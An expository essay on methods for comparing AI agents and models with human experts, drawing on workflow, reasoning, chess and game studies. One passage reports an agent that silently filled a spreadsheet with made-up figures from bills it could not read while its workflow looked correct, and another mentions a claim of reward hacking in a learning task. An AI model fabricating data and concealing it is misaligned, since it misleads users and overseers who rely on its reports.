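An observer may predict well what a cook does each evening by assuming that she counts back from the serving time, but can't tell from watching only her whether this method is standard or unusual. A professional chef could say that many restaurants time a set dinner this way, and could list other methods to look for in the film.

If chefs always rest a chicken before carving it and this cook never does, comparing them also reveals a habit that a viewer would have had no reason to notice from her film alone. Finally, the chef has names for parts of the work. Someone who doesn't cook may see stirring, scraping and pouring where the chef sees one step, "making the gravy".

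*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three people who each converted a spreadsheet file using a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. One pressed F12 to open the "Save As" window and finished in 42 actions. Another went through the File menu with keyboard shortcuts and took 70. The third moved through the menu item by item and took 100. Someone who watched only the third person would have had little reason to suspect that a much shorter route existed.

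### Whose practice, and with which tools

The first choice is who counts as an expert. Years of experience are easy to count but don't guarantee skill. Wang and colleagues, who compared people and AI agents on 16 work tasks, hired freelancers with relevant education and current work in the field, and screened them by their portfolios and client ratings. Checking how well the experts do the task itself is safer still. Many studies use students or online volunteers instead of experts. These studies can show whether a model works as people do, but not whether its method is good.

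They hired three people per task, which is few if experts use several methods. If a third of experts use a particular method, a random sample of three will miss it about 30% of the time, and a random sample of eight about 4%.

Giving everyone the same tools makes their steps easier to compare, but may force experts to work in an unfamiliar way. Wang and colleagues let people use any tools they liked, and 24.5% of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for a single step shared 76.8% of their workflow with people who used no AI. The overlap was only 40.3% for people who had AI do the whole task, because much of their work had become reviewing and debugging. A researcher who pooled all these people would be comparing AI agents with work done partly by other AI.

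The comparison also needs a common unit. A person may click and type hundreds of times to produce a file that an agent writes in one action. In this study, human runs averaged 981 actions and agent runs 34, even after a program merged people's repeated keypresses and scrolls. A broader unit such as "clean the data" can describe both, but the breadth of the units largely determines how similar the runs look.

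### How operators tune a particle accelerator

*Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025) used existing records to compare people at three levels of experience. Operators at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory adjust 27 settings to make the pulses of an X-ray laser as intense as possible. They could adjust the settings once each in about 10²⁸ different orders, which is too many to try.

The operators had written about 350,000 log entries between 2009 and 2022. The researchers used language-processing software to find the entries about tuning and the settings mentioned in them. They then grouped the data by the operators' experience into novices (under one year), intermediates (one to four years) and experts (over four years), and drew a network for each group. Each setting was a node, and settings that appeared together more often had a stronger link.

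*Community detection* looks for sets of nodes with strong links inside each set and weak links between sets. *Modularity* measures how well a division does this:

Q = Σ [L_c / L − (d_c / 2L)²]

L is the total strength of all the links, L_c is the total strength of the links inside community c, and d_c is the sum of its nodes' total link strengths. The squared term is the share of link strength expected inside the community if each node kept its total strength but linked to others at random. Suppose six settings form two triangles joined by a single link, and all seven links have strength 1. Each triangle has three links inside it and d_c = 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36. Putting all six settings in one community gives Q = 0.

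For each of the three groups of operators, the settings formed three communities, with modularity between 0.31 and 0.37. Only one or two settings changed community between groups. Specialists could name two of the communities, one containing the settings that move and steer the beam and the other containing those that affect its energy and compression. The third community contained the remaining settings.

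Rahman and colleagues take Q values above 0.3 as a sign of a strong division that is unlikely to arise by chance. This threshold seems too low, because the program searches for the division with the highest Q. Suppose 27 settings form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours. The ring has no natural groups, but cutting it into three stretches of nine gives Q = 3 × (8/27 − (18/54)²) ≈ 0.56. Stronger evidence is that three groups of operators produced nearly the same division. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to divide 27 settings into sets, so such close agreement can hardly be a coincidence.

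However, the agreement may reflect how the accelerator works more than the operators' strategy. If changing one setting upsets another, anyone who tunes the machine will end up adjusting both. Shared training could also produce this agreement.

Experience did make a difference within the communities. The researchers repeatedly merged the closest settings into larger clusters and recorded the distance at each merger. These distances were largest and most varied for novices, and shrank with experience. They changed more between novices and intermediates than between intermediates and experts. The shrinking distances could mean that experienced operators coordinate more settings at once, but these operators may also just write fuller log entries. The difference could also arise without any learning if weaker novices tended to leave.

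Co-occurrence doesn't show which setting the operator changed first, by how much, or whether the beam improved. An entry may even mention a setting because the operator decided to leave it alone. To find out how experts tune the machine, a researcher would need the time and size of each adjustment and the beam's intensity before and after it.

### Turning recordings into comparable steps

Wang and colleagues had much more detailed records: 48 human runs and 64 agent runs, with a screenshot for every action. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers turned each recording into a workflow, meaning a series of steps that each have a goal:

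1. A program measures how much the pixels change between consecutive screenshots. A large change, such as a switch from a browser to a code editor, marks a possible boundary between steps.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, merges neighbouring segments that serve the same purpose. For example, widening columns, making a header bold and adding borders become one formatting step.
3. The model describes the goal of each segment, then groups segments into larger steps and describes those too.
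4. To compare two runs, the model matches their steps and the researchers correct the matches.

They then calculated the share of steps across both workflows that had a match, and the share of matches that came in the same order. Suppose a person takes five steps: opening the files, cleaning the data, drawing a chart, making slides and checking them. An agent takes the same steps except the check. Eight of the nine steps across the two workflows match, or 89%, and all the matches are in order. The missing check may explain why the person's slides are better.

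| Comparison | Steps matched |
|---|---|
| People and agents, main steps | 83.0% |
| People who used no AI, with each other | 84.0% |
| Agents and people who used programs, finer steps | 34.9% |
| Agents and people who used other tools, finer steps | 7.1% |

In their main steps, agents resembled people about as much as people resembled each other, and 99.8% of the matching steps were in the same order. The instructions may explain much of this. For one task, they were to clean, analyse and plot some data before making slides, which left little room for a different order.

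Agents and people differed in the finer steps of their work. Agents had a program-use rate of 93.8%, even though they could also click and type like a person, while people used spreadsheets, slide software and other visual tools. The finer steps matched 34.9% of the time when people wrote programs and 7.1% when they did not. This gap suggests that the choice of tool explains much of the difference, though people who write programs may also differ from others in their training and in the tasks where they do so. Even when people wrote programs, about two thirds of the finer steps did not match.

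The comparison also revealed habits that a list of the agents' actions would not have suggested. People often went back to the instructions during a long task, which the researchers think may help them remember details or clear up an ambiguity before the next step. Proficient workers frequently checked intermediate results, as did some agents.

An agent's workflow can match an expert's even when the agent's work is wrong. In one run, an agent that couldn't read images of bills put made-up but plausible figures in a spreadsheet, and didn't mention this in its chain of thought. The workflow described the step as writing a program to extract data from the receipts, which is what the agent was supposed to do. An expert's workflow would contain much the same step. The model's quality check rated the actions in 95.6% of agent steps as fitting their descriptions, but a program that writes invented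 numbers to a file can look a lot like one that writes real ones. To find the fabrication, someone has to compare the spreadsheet with the bills.

The agents, including those running GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all date from 2025. Newer agents may use programs less or read bills without trouble.

### Comparing at several levels

A newer comparison, published by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues in October 2026, makes the choice of unit part of the analysis by describing every run at four levels: the physical operation, its effect on the screen, the method it belongs to, and the goal. One person may point at a button while another presses Tab six times to reach it. The operations differ, but both people are navigating to the button, perhaps as part of the same method.

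They analysed 30 computer tasks done by eight sighted people, eight blind people who used screen readers, and an agent in two set-ups, one of which used a screen reader. One of their measures, pattern similarity, compares how often short sequences of labels occur in two runs and has a maximum of 100.

| Level | Ordinary agent and sighted people | Sighted people with each other | Screen-reader agent and blind people | Blind people with each other |
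|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 42.8 | 86.2 | 88.7 | 93.8 |
| Methods | 73.5 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 71.4 |

The similarity of 73.5 would mean little without the columns comparing people with each other. With them, it shows that the agent's methods were nearly as close to those of sighted people as sighted people's methods were to one another's. Part of the gap closed because people resembled each other less in their methods than in their operations.

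High similarity at one level can hide differences at another. The screen-reader agent used the keyboard, as blind people did, but it used 102 different keys and shortcuts, while blind people used 225. It almost never muted the speech, while blind people muted it about three times in every hundred actions. The default agent verified its work more often than sighted people did, so agents do not always check less than people.

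Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also report that agents omitted side goals such as looking for help or closing extra windows. They counted 45 different goals for the ordinary agent and 86 for sighted people, but these totals overstate the difference because they compare one agent's runs with those of eight people. The average number of goals per run is a fairer measure, at 1.17 for the screen-reader agent and about 1.5 for people.

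The method labels are imperfect. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned them and agreed with human coders on 79.5% of actions. Most disagreements were about where one method ended and the next began.

### Reasoning about ill-defined problems

Comparing reasoning is harder, because the researcher has only words to study. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 problems that needed no special knowledge. Ten were story problems with clear answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended case analyses. People recruited online produced 1,346 think-aloud recordings. Fifteen open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, each produced one chain of thought per problem.

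GPT-4.1 scored every transcript on 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from the goal. Each element scored 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The researchers adjusted the scores for length, since longer transcripts contain more of almost every element.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Putting steps in order | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| Generalising from particular cases | 0.49 | 0.79 |
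| Judging whether the reasoning is on track | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge and abilities | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Taking account of the circumstances | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Models scored higher on most elements, but this doesn't show that people reasoned less. Ericsson and Simon found that people don't report the steps that practice has made automatic. The two elements on which people clearly scored higher are therefore more informative.

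People's reasoning also gave clearer signs of failure. Their logical coherence scored 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, while models stayed highly coherent even when wrong. Someone who has learned to spot confusion in students' reasoning may therefore miss a model's mistakes. Checking individual steps was a better sign for models, scoring 0.79 in correct answers and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

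Models most often started building a solution before working out what the problem involved. Successful reasoning, in both people and models, first identified the important features and constraints. On ill-structured problems, instructing models to follow the order found in successful reasoning raised the accuracy of the strongest models by 9.7 percentage points but made weaker models less accurate. This is better evidence that the order matters than the original correlation. However, on problems without a definite answer, GPT-4.1 judged each response using one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a reference, so a response might score well partly by resembling Claude's.

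An earlier version of the study had only 54 human recordings. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported, based on that version, that people used more abstraction than models. In the larger version, models score higher on abstraction, which the study defines as generalising from particular cases. The larger sample may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the new version also used new problems, but 54 recordings were weak evidence for a claim about how people think.

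### Choosing what to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the solver choose the goal, which the researcher sets in most comparisons. In each of 144 rounds, the solver picked one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes shared hidden parts, so learning one could help with another. A surprise test then covered all six potions and two new ones. Nobody received extra pay or credit for learning the recipes.

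The researchers compared data from 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. They used *entropy*, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, to measure how widely each solver spread its choices, where pᵢ is the share of rounds spent on potion i. Entropy is 0 for a solver that always chooses the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one that chooses all six equally often. People averaged 1.67, and most models scored lower.

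People got 40% of their attempts right while learning and 64% in the test on the original potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people while learning, then dropped sharply in the test because they had kept making potions they already knew. Gemini scored almost perfectly on the original potions, but its runs varied less than people did. Many people tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, so they only had to remember the last combination they had tried. No model did this as much.

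Nobody had told GPT-5 and Qwen3 about the test, so making a known potion again was a sensible way to get more correct results. It was a poor strategy only for learning all the recipes. Molinaro and colleagues nevertheless describe the repetition as a sign of reward hacking. They also make the related point that the danger lies in ignoring how far models' choices differ from people's, not in the difference itself.

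GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop in the test but had little effect on which potions it chose. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 play the same on-screen version that people played, and reached the same overall conclusions.

### Thinking of uses for a brick

People who list unusual uses for a brick may stay with one idea, such as breaking things, or jump between unrelated ones. Psychologists call these approaches *persistent* and *flexible*. Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, measured both in 220 students and in 440 lists from eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. The models are old, but the method still works as an example.

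A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and sorted the answers into categories. It counted a jump when an answer was in a different category from the previous one and the two differed enough in meaning. The second condition avoids counting a jump when two similar answers fall on either side of a category boundary. A jump scores 1 and no jump scores 0, so if the second, third and fourth answers score 1, 0 and 1, the running total is 1, 1, 2. The researchers grouped people by the shape of this total over their first 18 answers, then assigned each model's list of answers to the closest human group.

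People and models made a similar number of jumps. Among models, flexible lists, which had more jumps, were more original than persistent ones, while flexible and persistent people were about equally original. Models were also less consistent between tasks. The correlation between the number of jumps for a brick and the number for a paperclip was 0.42 in people and 0.22 in models.

The brick analysis leaves out students with fewer ideas, because only 97 of the 220 gave enough answers. The researchers also asked for names of animals and excluded two models that listed them alphabetically. This kept the comparison simple, but listing alphabetically is also a strategy, and neither "persistent" nor "flexible" describes it.

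### When experts disagree

Experts may give different names to the same method, and a shared codebook can help with this. They may also use different methods, in which case averaging them would create a standard that none of the experts follows.

It is better to compare the solver with each expert separately. Suppose three chefs' workflows have pairwise overlaps of 80%, 60% and 55%. If an agent's workflow overlaps with theirs by 78%, 62% and 57%, it differs from the chefs about as much as they differ from one another. If the figures are 30%, 25% and 20%, the agent is doing something that none of them does. Molinaro and colleagues made a similar check across several measures of choice and found that every model was further from the nearest person than people typically were from the person nearest to them.

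The researcher should also ask the experts why they disagree. A restaurant chef may cook the chicken in advance because guests arrive at different times, while a private chef times it to be ready at seven. Both may be right for their own goals, but only the chef whose goal matches the cook's is a fair comparison.

### When a difference is not a mistake

A comparison can show that two groups work differently, as Rmus and colleagues' classifiers did, without showing that either works badly. In the study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, blind people took an average of 9.72 actions each time they navigated to something, compared with 1.30 for sighted people. The two groups needed similar numbers of actions to select things or type. Screen readers make people move through a page piece by piece, so the sighted average is not a fair standard for judging how efficiently blind people navigate.

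To decide whether a difference is a mistake, a researcher needs to know how it affects the work. Wang and colleagues found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully, so writing a program instead of using a spreadsheet is not in itself a mistake. It becomes a mistake when the agent can't see that its slides are unreadable. The researcher can test this by having the agent look at the finished slides and revise them. If the slides improve, the missing check was probably the problem, and the agent can keep using programs.

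### A faulty baseline

A comparison can also mislead when one side performs badly for reasons unrelated to its method. In the online game Quantum Moves, players fetched a sloshing liquid and carried it home without spilling it. The liquid represented an atom, and the player's tool represented optical tweezers, a beam of light that can hold and move it. The game's makers wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that players succeeded where a purely numerical program failed. Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* reported that players had found strategies the computer missed.

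Sels (2017), in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, showed that a simple program could find very good solutions in a few thousand trials, whereas the *Nature* paper had reported 740 million trials for its best program. *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves. A Verification* (2019) confirmed that standard programs beat the players. Mølmer and Sherson (2019), in *(Of course) algorithms beat gamers at solving quantum control problems*, defended the original paper, partly by arguing that it had never claimed players could solve the problem to any desired accuracy. They later withdrew their reply.

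The explanation came when the authors shared their code. Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, found a single wrong sign. The effect of the tweezers at a point x depends on

A exp(−32(x − p)²),

where p is their position and A is their strength. To improve A, the program needed to know how this expression changes with A, which is exp(−32(x − p)²). The code had a minus sign in front, so the program adjusted the strength in the wrong direction and gradually turned the tweezers off.

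With the sign corrected, the program beat every player's solution in Grønlund's tests. ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the makers' own account, says the corrected program did about as well as players and computer combined. It acknowledges that the makers had compared players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". *Nature* retracted the paper in 2020.

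The faulty program also led the researchers to credit players with a strategy they had not used. The paper described two strategies, one in which the tweezers stopped just short of the atom and came back, and another in which they went past it first. Grønlund plotted the players' original moves and found practically only the first. The researchers had identified the strategies from players' solutions that the program had already refined. The program could hardly change the strength of the tweezers, so when a player had set it too low, the program compensated by moving the tweezers past the atom.

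As the time allowed for moving the atom got shorter, the faulty program went from near-perfect to useless almost at once, while the others got worse gradually. This difference was a warning sign, and a plot of the tweezers' strength would have shown its cause. Plotting the players' original moves, before any program altered them, would have shown that the second strategy was not theirs.

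## When an AI system's strategy is unfamiliar to experts

Comparing a solver with experts works well as long as the experts have seen something like the solver's method before. Suppose the cook turns the oven off for twenty minutes halfway through roasting the chicken, and the chicken is excellent. A chef who watches the film might explain this as noise (a power cut), a mistake (a lapse of memory) or a familiar plan badly carried out (a clumsy attempt to rest the meat). All three explanations would be wrong if turning the oven off is what makes the chicken good.

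### How experts explain play they did not produce

Sports commentators do much the same job as the chef. They explain decisions from outside and can't ask the players. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed the commentary on ten professional games of StarCraft II, the war game that Sequeira and colleagues later used to study trained agents. The players were all human, and a pair of commentators explained each game live. The 16 commentators gave 1,024 explanations in total.

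The commentators nearly always kept a list on screen of what each player was currently building. They opened a list of each side's troops 51 times, 30 of them when a fight was about to start, and usually checked the losses only after a fight. They could see the whole map, but they switched to one player's view 36 times, mostly to judge what that player's scouts had found. Anyone who skips this step may call a decision foolish when it was sensible given what the player knew.

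| Question the commentators answered | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 |
| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should one play? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

(Some explanations answered more than one question.)

Dodge and colleagues suggest that commentators rarely gave reasons because they had no time or the audience already knew them. Instead, they often stated a rule of good play that implied a reason. One pair said that with four enemy units on the map, a player needs more fighters and so can build fewer workers. A listener can infer from this why the player had stopped making workers. Stating a rule is quick, and it works for players who follow the usual rules. But the commentators could have said the same thing if the player had stopped for a different reason, and the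 audience would have had no way to tell.

Commentators also had to explain events they had not seen. While one pair had the camera on a fight, a base was destroyed in a second fight elsewhere. The pair noticed that the base was gone and worked out that it must have fallen "during all that action". They were probably right, but a researcher who uses such commentary should mark it as a reconstruction. Dodge and colleagues sorted the explanations by type but did not check them with the players, so we can't tell from the study how often the experts were right.

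Experts' beliefs about the solver can also affect what they see. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, showed a replay to ten pairs of students who played the game. They told the students that one player was an AI system with some flaws, although both were human professionals. The students generally believed it. One said of the supposed AI that "he must have been programmed to spam", meaning to repeat an action over and over. When it behaved like a person, another student suggested that the AI was trying to act like a human, an explanation that could reconcile any humanlike behaviour with the belief that the player was an AI.

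No group knew the truth, so we can't tell how much the label changed the students' explanations. A researcher could find out by telling half the viewers that the player is a person and the other half that it is an AI system.

Students asked about half of their "why" questions because they saw something unexpected or didn't see something they expected. Two pairs who commented that the play was standard asked no "why" questions. An unfamiliar strategy that starts like a familiar one may therefore get little scrutiny. These are rough patterns, because two talkative pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions.

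### Reviewing an AI player step by step

A set procedure might make people look more closely. The US Army developed the *after-action review*, in which a facilitator takes a team through what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested a version for AI systems on 65 people who played strategy games but had never taken an AI course.

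The participants watched an agent lose a simplified game of StarCraft II. The game paused at two decisions. Each time, the participants predicted the agent's next action, watched what it did, and then searched a diagram of its reasoning for problems. The diagram showed some of the actions the agent had considered, what it predicted would follow from each, and its estimated chance of winning. The researchers knew of ten faults in the diagram.

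Thirty-three people, chosen by coin toss, did the structured review. They wrote down what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They then had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found. The other 32 wrote down only what the agent had done, and searched the diagram in any order.

| Average per person | Structured review | Free search |
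|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the known faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The structured group found almost three times as many of the faults but still missed more than three quarters of the total. They also spent longer on the task, so it is unclear whether the questions, the fixed order, the labels or the extra time made the difference. Khanna and colleagues had exaggerated some of the faults because people in early trials could hardly find them.

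The faults were also ones that people can detect from the rules of the game. In one, the agent expected its opponent to have two troops of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could make them, at one per round. An unfamiliar strategy breaks no rules, so these results don't show that a structured review would help anyone recognise one. A report that the agent had chosen a bad plan would have counted as a false alarm by this measure, even if the plan was bad.

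### Looking for ideas that people lack

Experts' vocabulary fits AI systems to some extent. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the numbers inside its network. The fit may get worse further into a network, which processes each position in a series of stages called layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or they may drop information that the network no longer needs to choose a move.

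Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. At a given layer, the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The concept's direction is another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the position shows the concept.

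To find v, a program compares lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. If the chosen line involves more of the concept, then at every step t

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,

where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from the rejected one. (For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the lists that satisfy this, the program picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which tends to leave most of them at zero. In practice the inequality needs some margin, because a list made up entirely of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.

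Suppose a tiny network represents each position with three numbers. Over two steps, the chosen line gives (2, 1, 5) and (3, 0, 5), and the rejected line gives (1, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 5). With v = (1, 0, 0), the chosen line scores 2 and 3, and the rejected line scores 1 and 1. The first number alone separates the lines by at least 1 at each step.

The main layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers. With so many to choose from, a program will almost always find some direction that separates one pair of lines, so most of the work lies in throwing out directions that mean nothing or that people already know. They did this in three ways:

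1. **Late learning.** They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and used only positions where the two preferred different moves. The gap was 75 points on the Elo scale, so the stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one.
2. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate a concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if its own positions taught the student more. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
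3. **Novelty.** They fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns of activity in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive the last two stages.

Passing the novelty test shows that a concept is unusual in human games, but someone may still have thought of it. The program found the concepts in AlphaZero's own games, so we would expect to reconstruct them somewhat better from those games than from human games, even if people already knew them. Grandmasters may also know an idea but seldom play it. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be short of time or energy, while AlphaZero was trained to find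 the best move.

### What an unfamiliar plan looks like

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, then retreated it to e3 after a black pawn advanced to h6 and attacked it. This looks like dithering to an observer, because the bishop ends up where the grandmaster put it in one move.

A strong player would recognise the first two moves as a familiar plan to provoke a pawn move that weakens the squares around the king. AlphaZero then planned to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count, and carried on developing its pieces. After the sacrifice, White stands better if the pawn is on h6 but is lost if it isn't. A commentator who said only that the first two moves provoke a weakness would be correct, but would miss that they were played to make the sacrifice work.

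Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this and similar positions as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete. It would fit much good chess, and a reader couldn't use it to decide when to offer the queen. They also argue that a new concept will resemble old ones however it is worded, because words are tied to ideas people already have. They therefore taught the concepts through examples.

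### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four top grandmasters who all hold or have held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

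| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, which would happen by luck one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this gain a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three times its standard error, rather than seven times, but that is still decent evidence that the scores rose for some reason other than luck.

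The study is much weaker evidence about why the grandmasters did better on the second set of puzzles, because it had no control group that studied something else or nothing. The grandmasters may have warmed up, or the second set may have been easier. The puzzles were split at random, but with so few per concept, one set could easily have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility, and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

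The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues adds that grandmasters sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Such players already have the idea. If seeing AlphaZero's solutions makes them trust it more, their scores will rise even though they haven't learned a new concept.

### Did they learn the concept?

The grandmasters may have improved because they learned AlphaZero's concepts, or because they picked up something more general from good examples, such as caring less about material. The difference hardly matters to a player who wants to win more games, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to say that people now understand AlphaZero's strategy.

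The student networks learned a concept faster from that concept's positions than from random ones. But training on the concept's positions also improved their play in random positions, and by more than training on random positions did. The concept's positions were apparently better training material in general, so some of the grandmasters' improvement may also have been general rather than specific to the concepts.

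An experiment could distinguish between the two readings by having one group of players study concept A and another study concept B, then testing everyone on both. Suppose players solve 25% of the puzzles beforehand. If they learn the concepts they studied, the first group might reach 50% on A and 30% on B, and the second group the reverse. If they learn only to look for strange moves, both groups might reach 40% on both. The test should also include positions where the strange move is bad and the natural one is right. Players who only learned to distrust natural moves would do worse on these positions than before.

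It would be hard to find enough players. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 47% on one concept would require about 260 answers per group. If each player attempts 12 puzzles, that means at least 22 players per group, and more if some players are much better than others. There are few world champions, so most of the players would have to be weaker, and Schut and colleagues suspect that only players at the frontier of human knowledge can learn these concepts from examples alone.

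A control group is easier to arrange when the task is new to everyone. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, players learned from machines to accept early losses, while 15 control groups had no machines. People who learned directly from the machines earned about 405 points more than people at the same stage in the control groups. Three generations later, the advantage was still about 229 points, with a 95% interval from 72 to 407. The researchers also measured separately whether players made the machines' moves and whether they could put the strategy into words. Measuring both would be useful in the chess study, since a grandmaster might find AlphaZero's move but give a reason unrelated to the concept. But people already have words for accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, so the experiment can't show how well people learn a strategy they have no words for.

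### Recording what the experts cannot explain

Researchers can't give experts a vocabulary they don't have, but they can preserve the evidence that one is needed. They can first ask experts to describe what the solver did before judging whether it was good. For example, "turns the oven off at six and on again at twenty past" describes the behaviour, while "forgets the oven" already judges it. As with coders, it helps to hide the result and, where possible, whether the solver is a person or a machine. Experts can also predict each step before they see it, as Khanna and colleagues' participants did. The steps they fail to predict are worth re-examining.

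Experts should write their descriptions separately, because if they work in pairs, both may accept the first plausible explanation. The researcher can then compare the descriptions. If three chefs agree that a cook turned the oven off but give three different reasons, each has probably assumed the most similar plan they already know. A reason is also suspect if it would have explained the opposite action equally well. Explanations can also be checked against what the cook does next. If a chef thinks the cook is resting the chicken, the cook should carve it soon afterwards. If the cook turns the oven back on instead, the explanation has failed, and the chef should not try to save it by adding that the cook changed her mind.

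Finally, experts should be free to answer "I can't explain this", and researchers should count those answers. Some people in the structured review labelled a problem "can't understand". Khanna and colleagues reasonably grouped this with labels like "bored", since they were looking for known faults, but anyone looking for unfamiliar strategies should keep it separate. Each entry should give the situation, the action and what the experts had expected instead, so that the researcher can look for the same action in other runs. If the cook turned the oven off on one evening in thirty, it may well have been a power cut. But if she did it every time she roasted a large chicken and never with a small one, she probably has a method, even though no chef can yet say what it is for.

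## Testing whether the proposed strategy is the real one

Suppose the researcher now has two explanations of why the cook turns the oven off. Under the weight rule, she does it when the chicken weighs more than two kilos, and under the colour rule, when the skin is brown but the middle is still raw. Large chickens take longer to cook, so they are usually the ones that brown too early, and both rules fit all thirty evenings.

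Prediction is the weakest of the three main tests. Researchers check which rule better predicts what the cook does on evenings that weren't used to write either rule. Perturbation is a stronger test, in which researchers create a situation where the rules disagree, for example by covering a large chicken with foil so that the skin stays pale. Intervention would be stronger still. Researchers would change the weight the cook remembers from 2.5 kilos to 1.5, then see whether she leaves the oven on. They can't do that to a cook, but they can do something like it to an AI system.

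### Predicting new runs

The researcher might write the rules from twenty of the evenings and test them on the other ten. It is best to hold back whole evenings, because two moments from the same evening involve the same chicken. A claim about cooks in general must be tested on cooks nobody has studied yet.

Each rule has to give a probability to everything the cook might do. Suppose that on the test evenings she looks into the oven twenty times, and each time either leaves it on or turns it off. If the weight rule gave a probability of 0.6 to each thing she did, and the colour rule gave 0.5, the evidence favours the weight rule by

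(0.6 / 0.5)²⁰ = 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 to 1.

The ratio grows quickly with the number of actions. Ten actions would favour the weight rule by only 6 to 1, but forty would favour it by about 1,470 to 1. One action that the rule makes very unlikely can cancel the advantage from many others. If the weight rule had given a probability of 0.01 to one of the twenty actions, the ratio would be 1.2¹⁹ × (0.01 / 0.5) ≈ 0.64, slightly in favour of the colour rule. A rule should therefore allow for slips and never give a probability of zero to something the cook could do.

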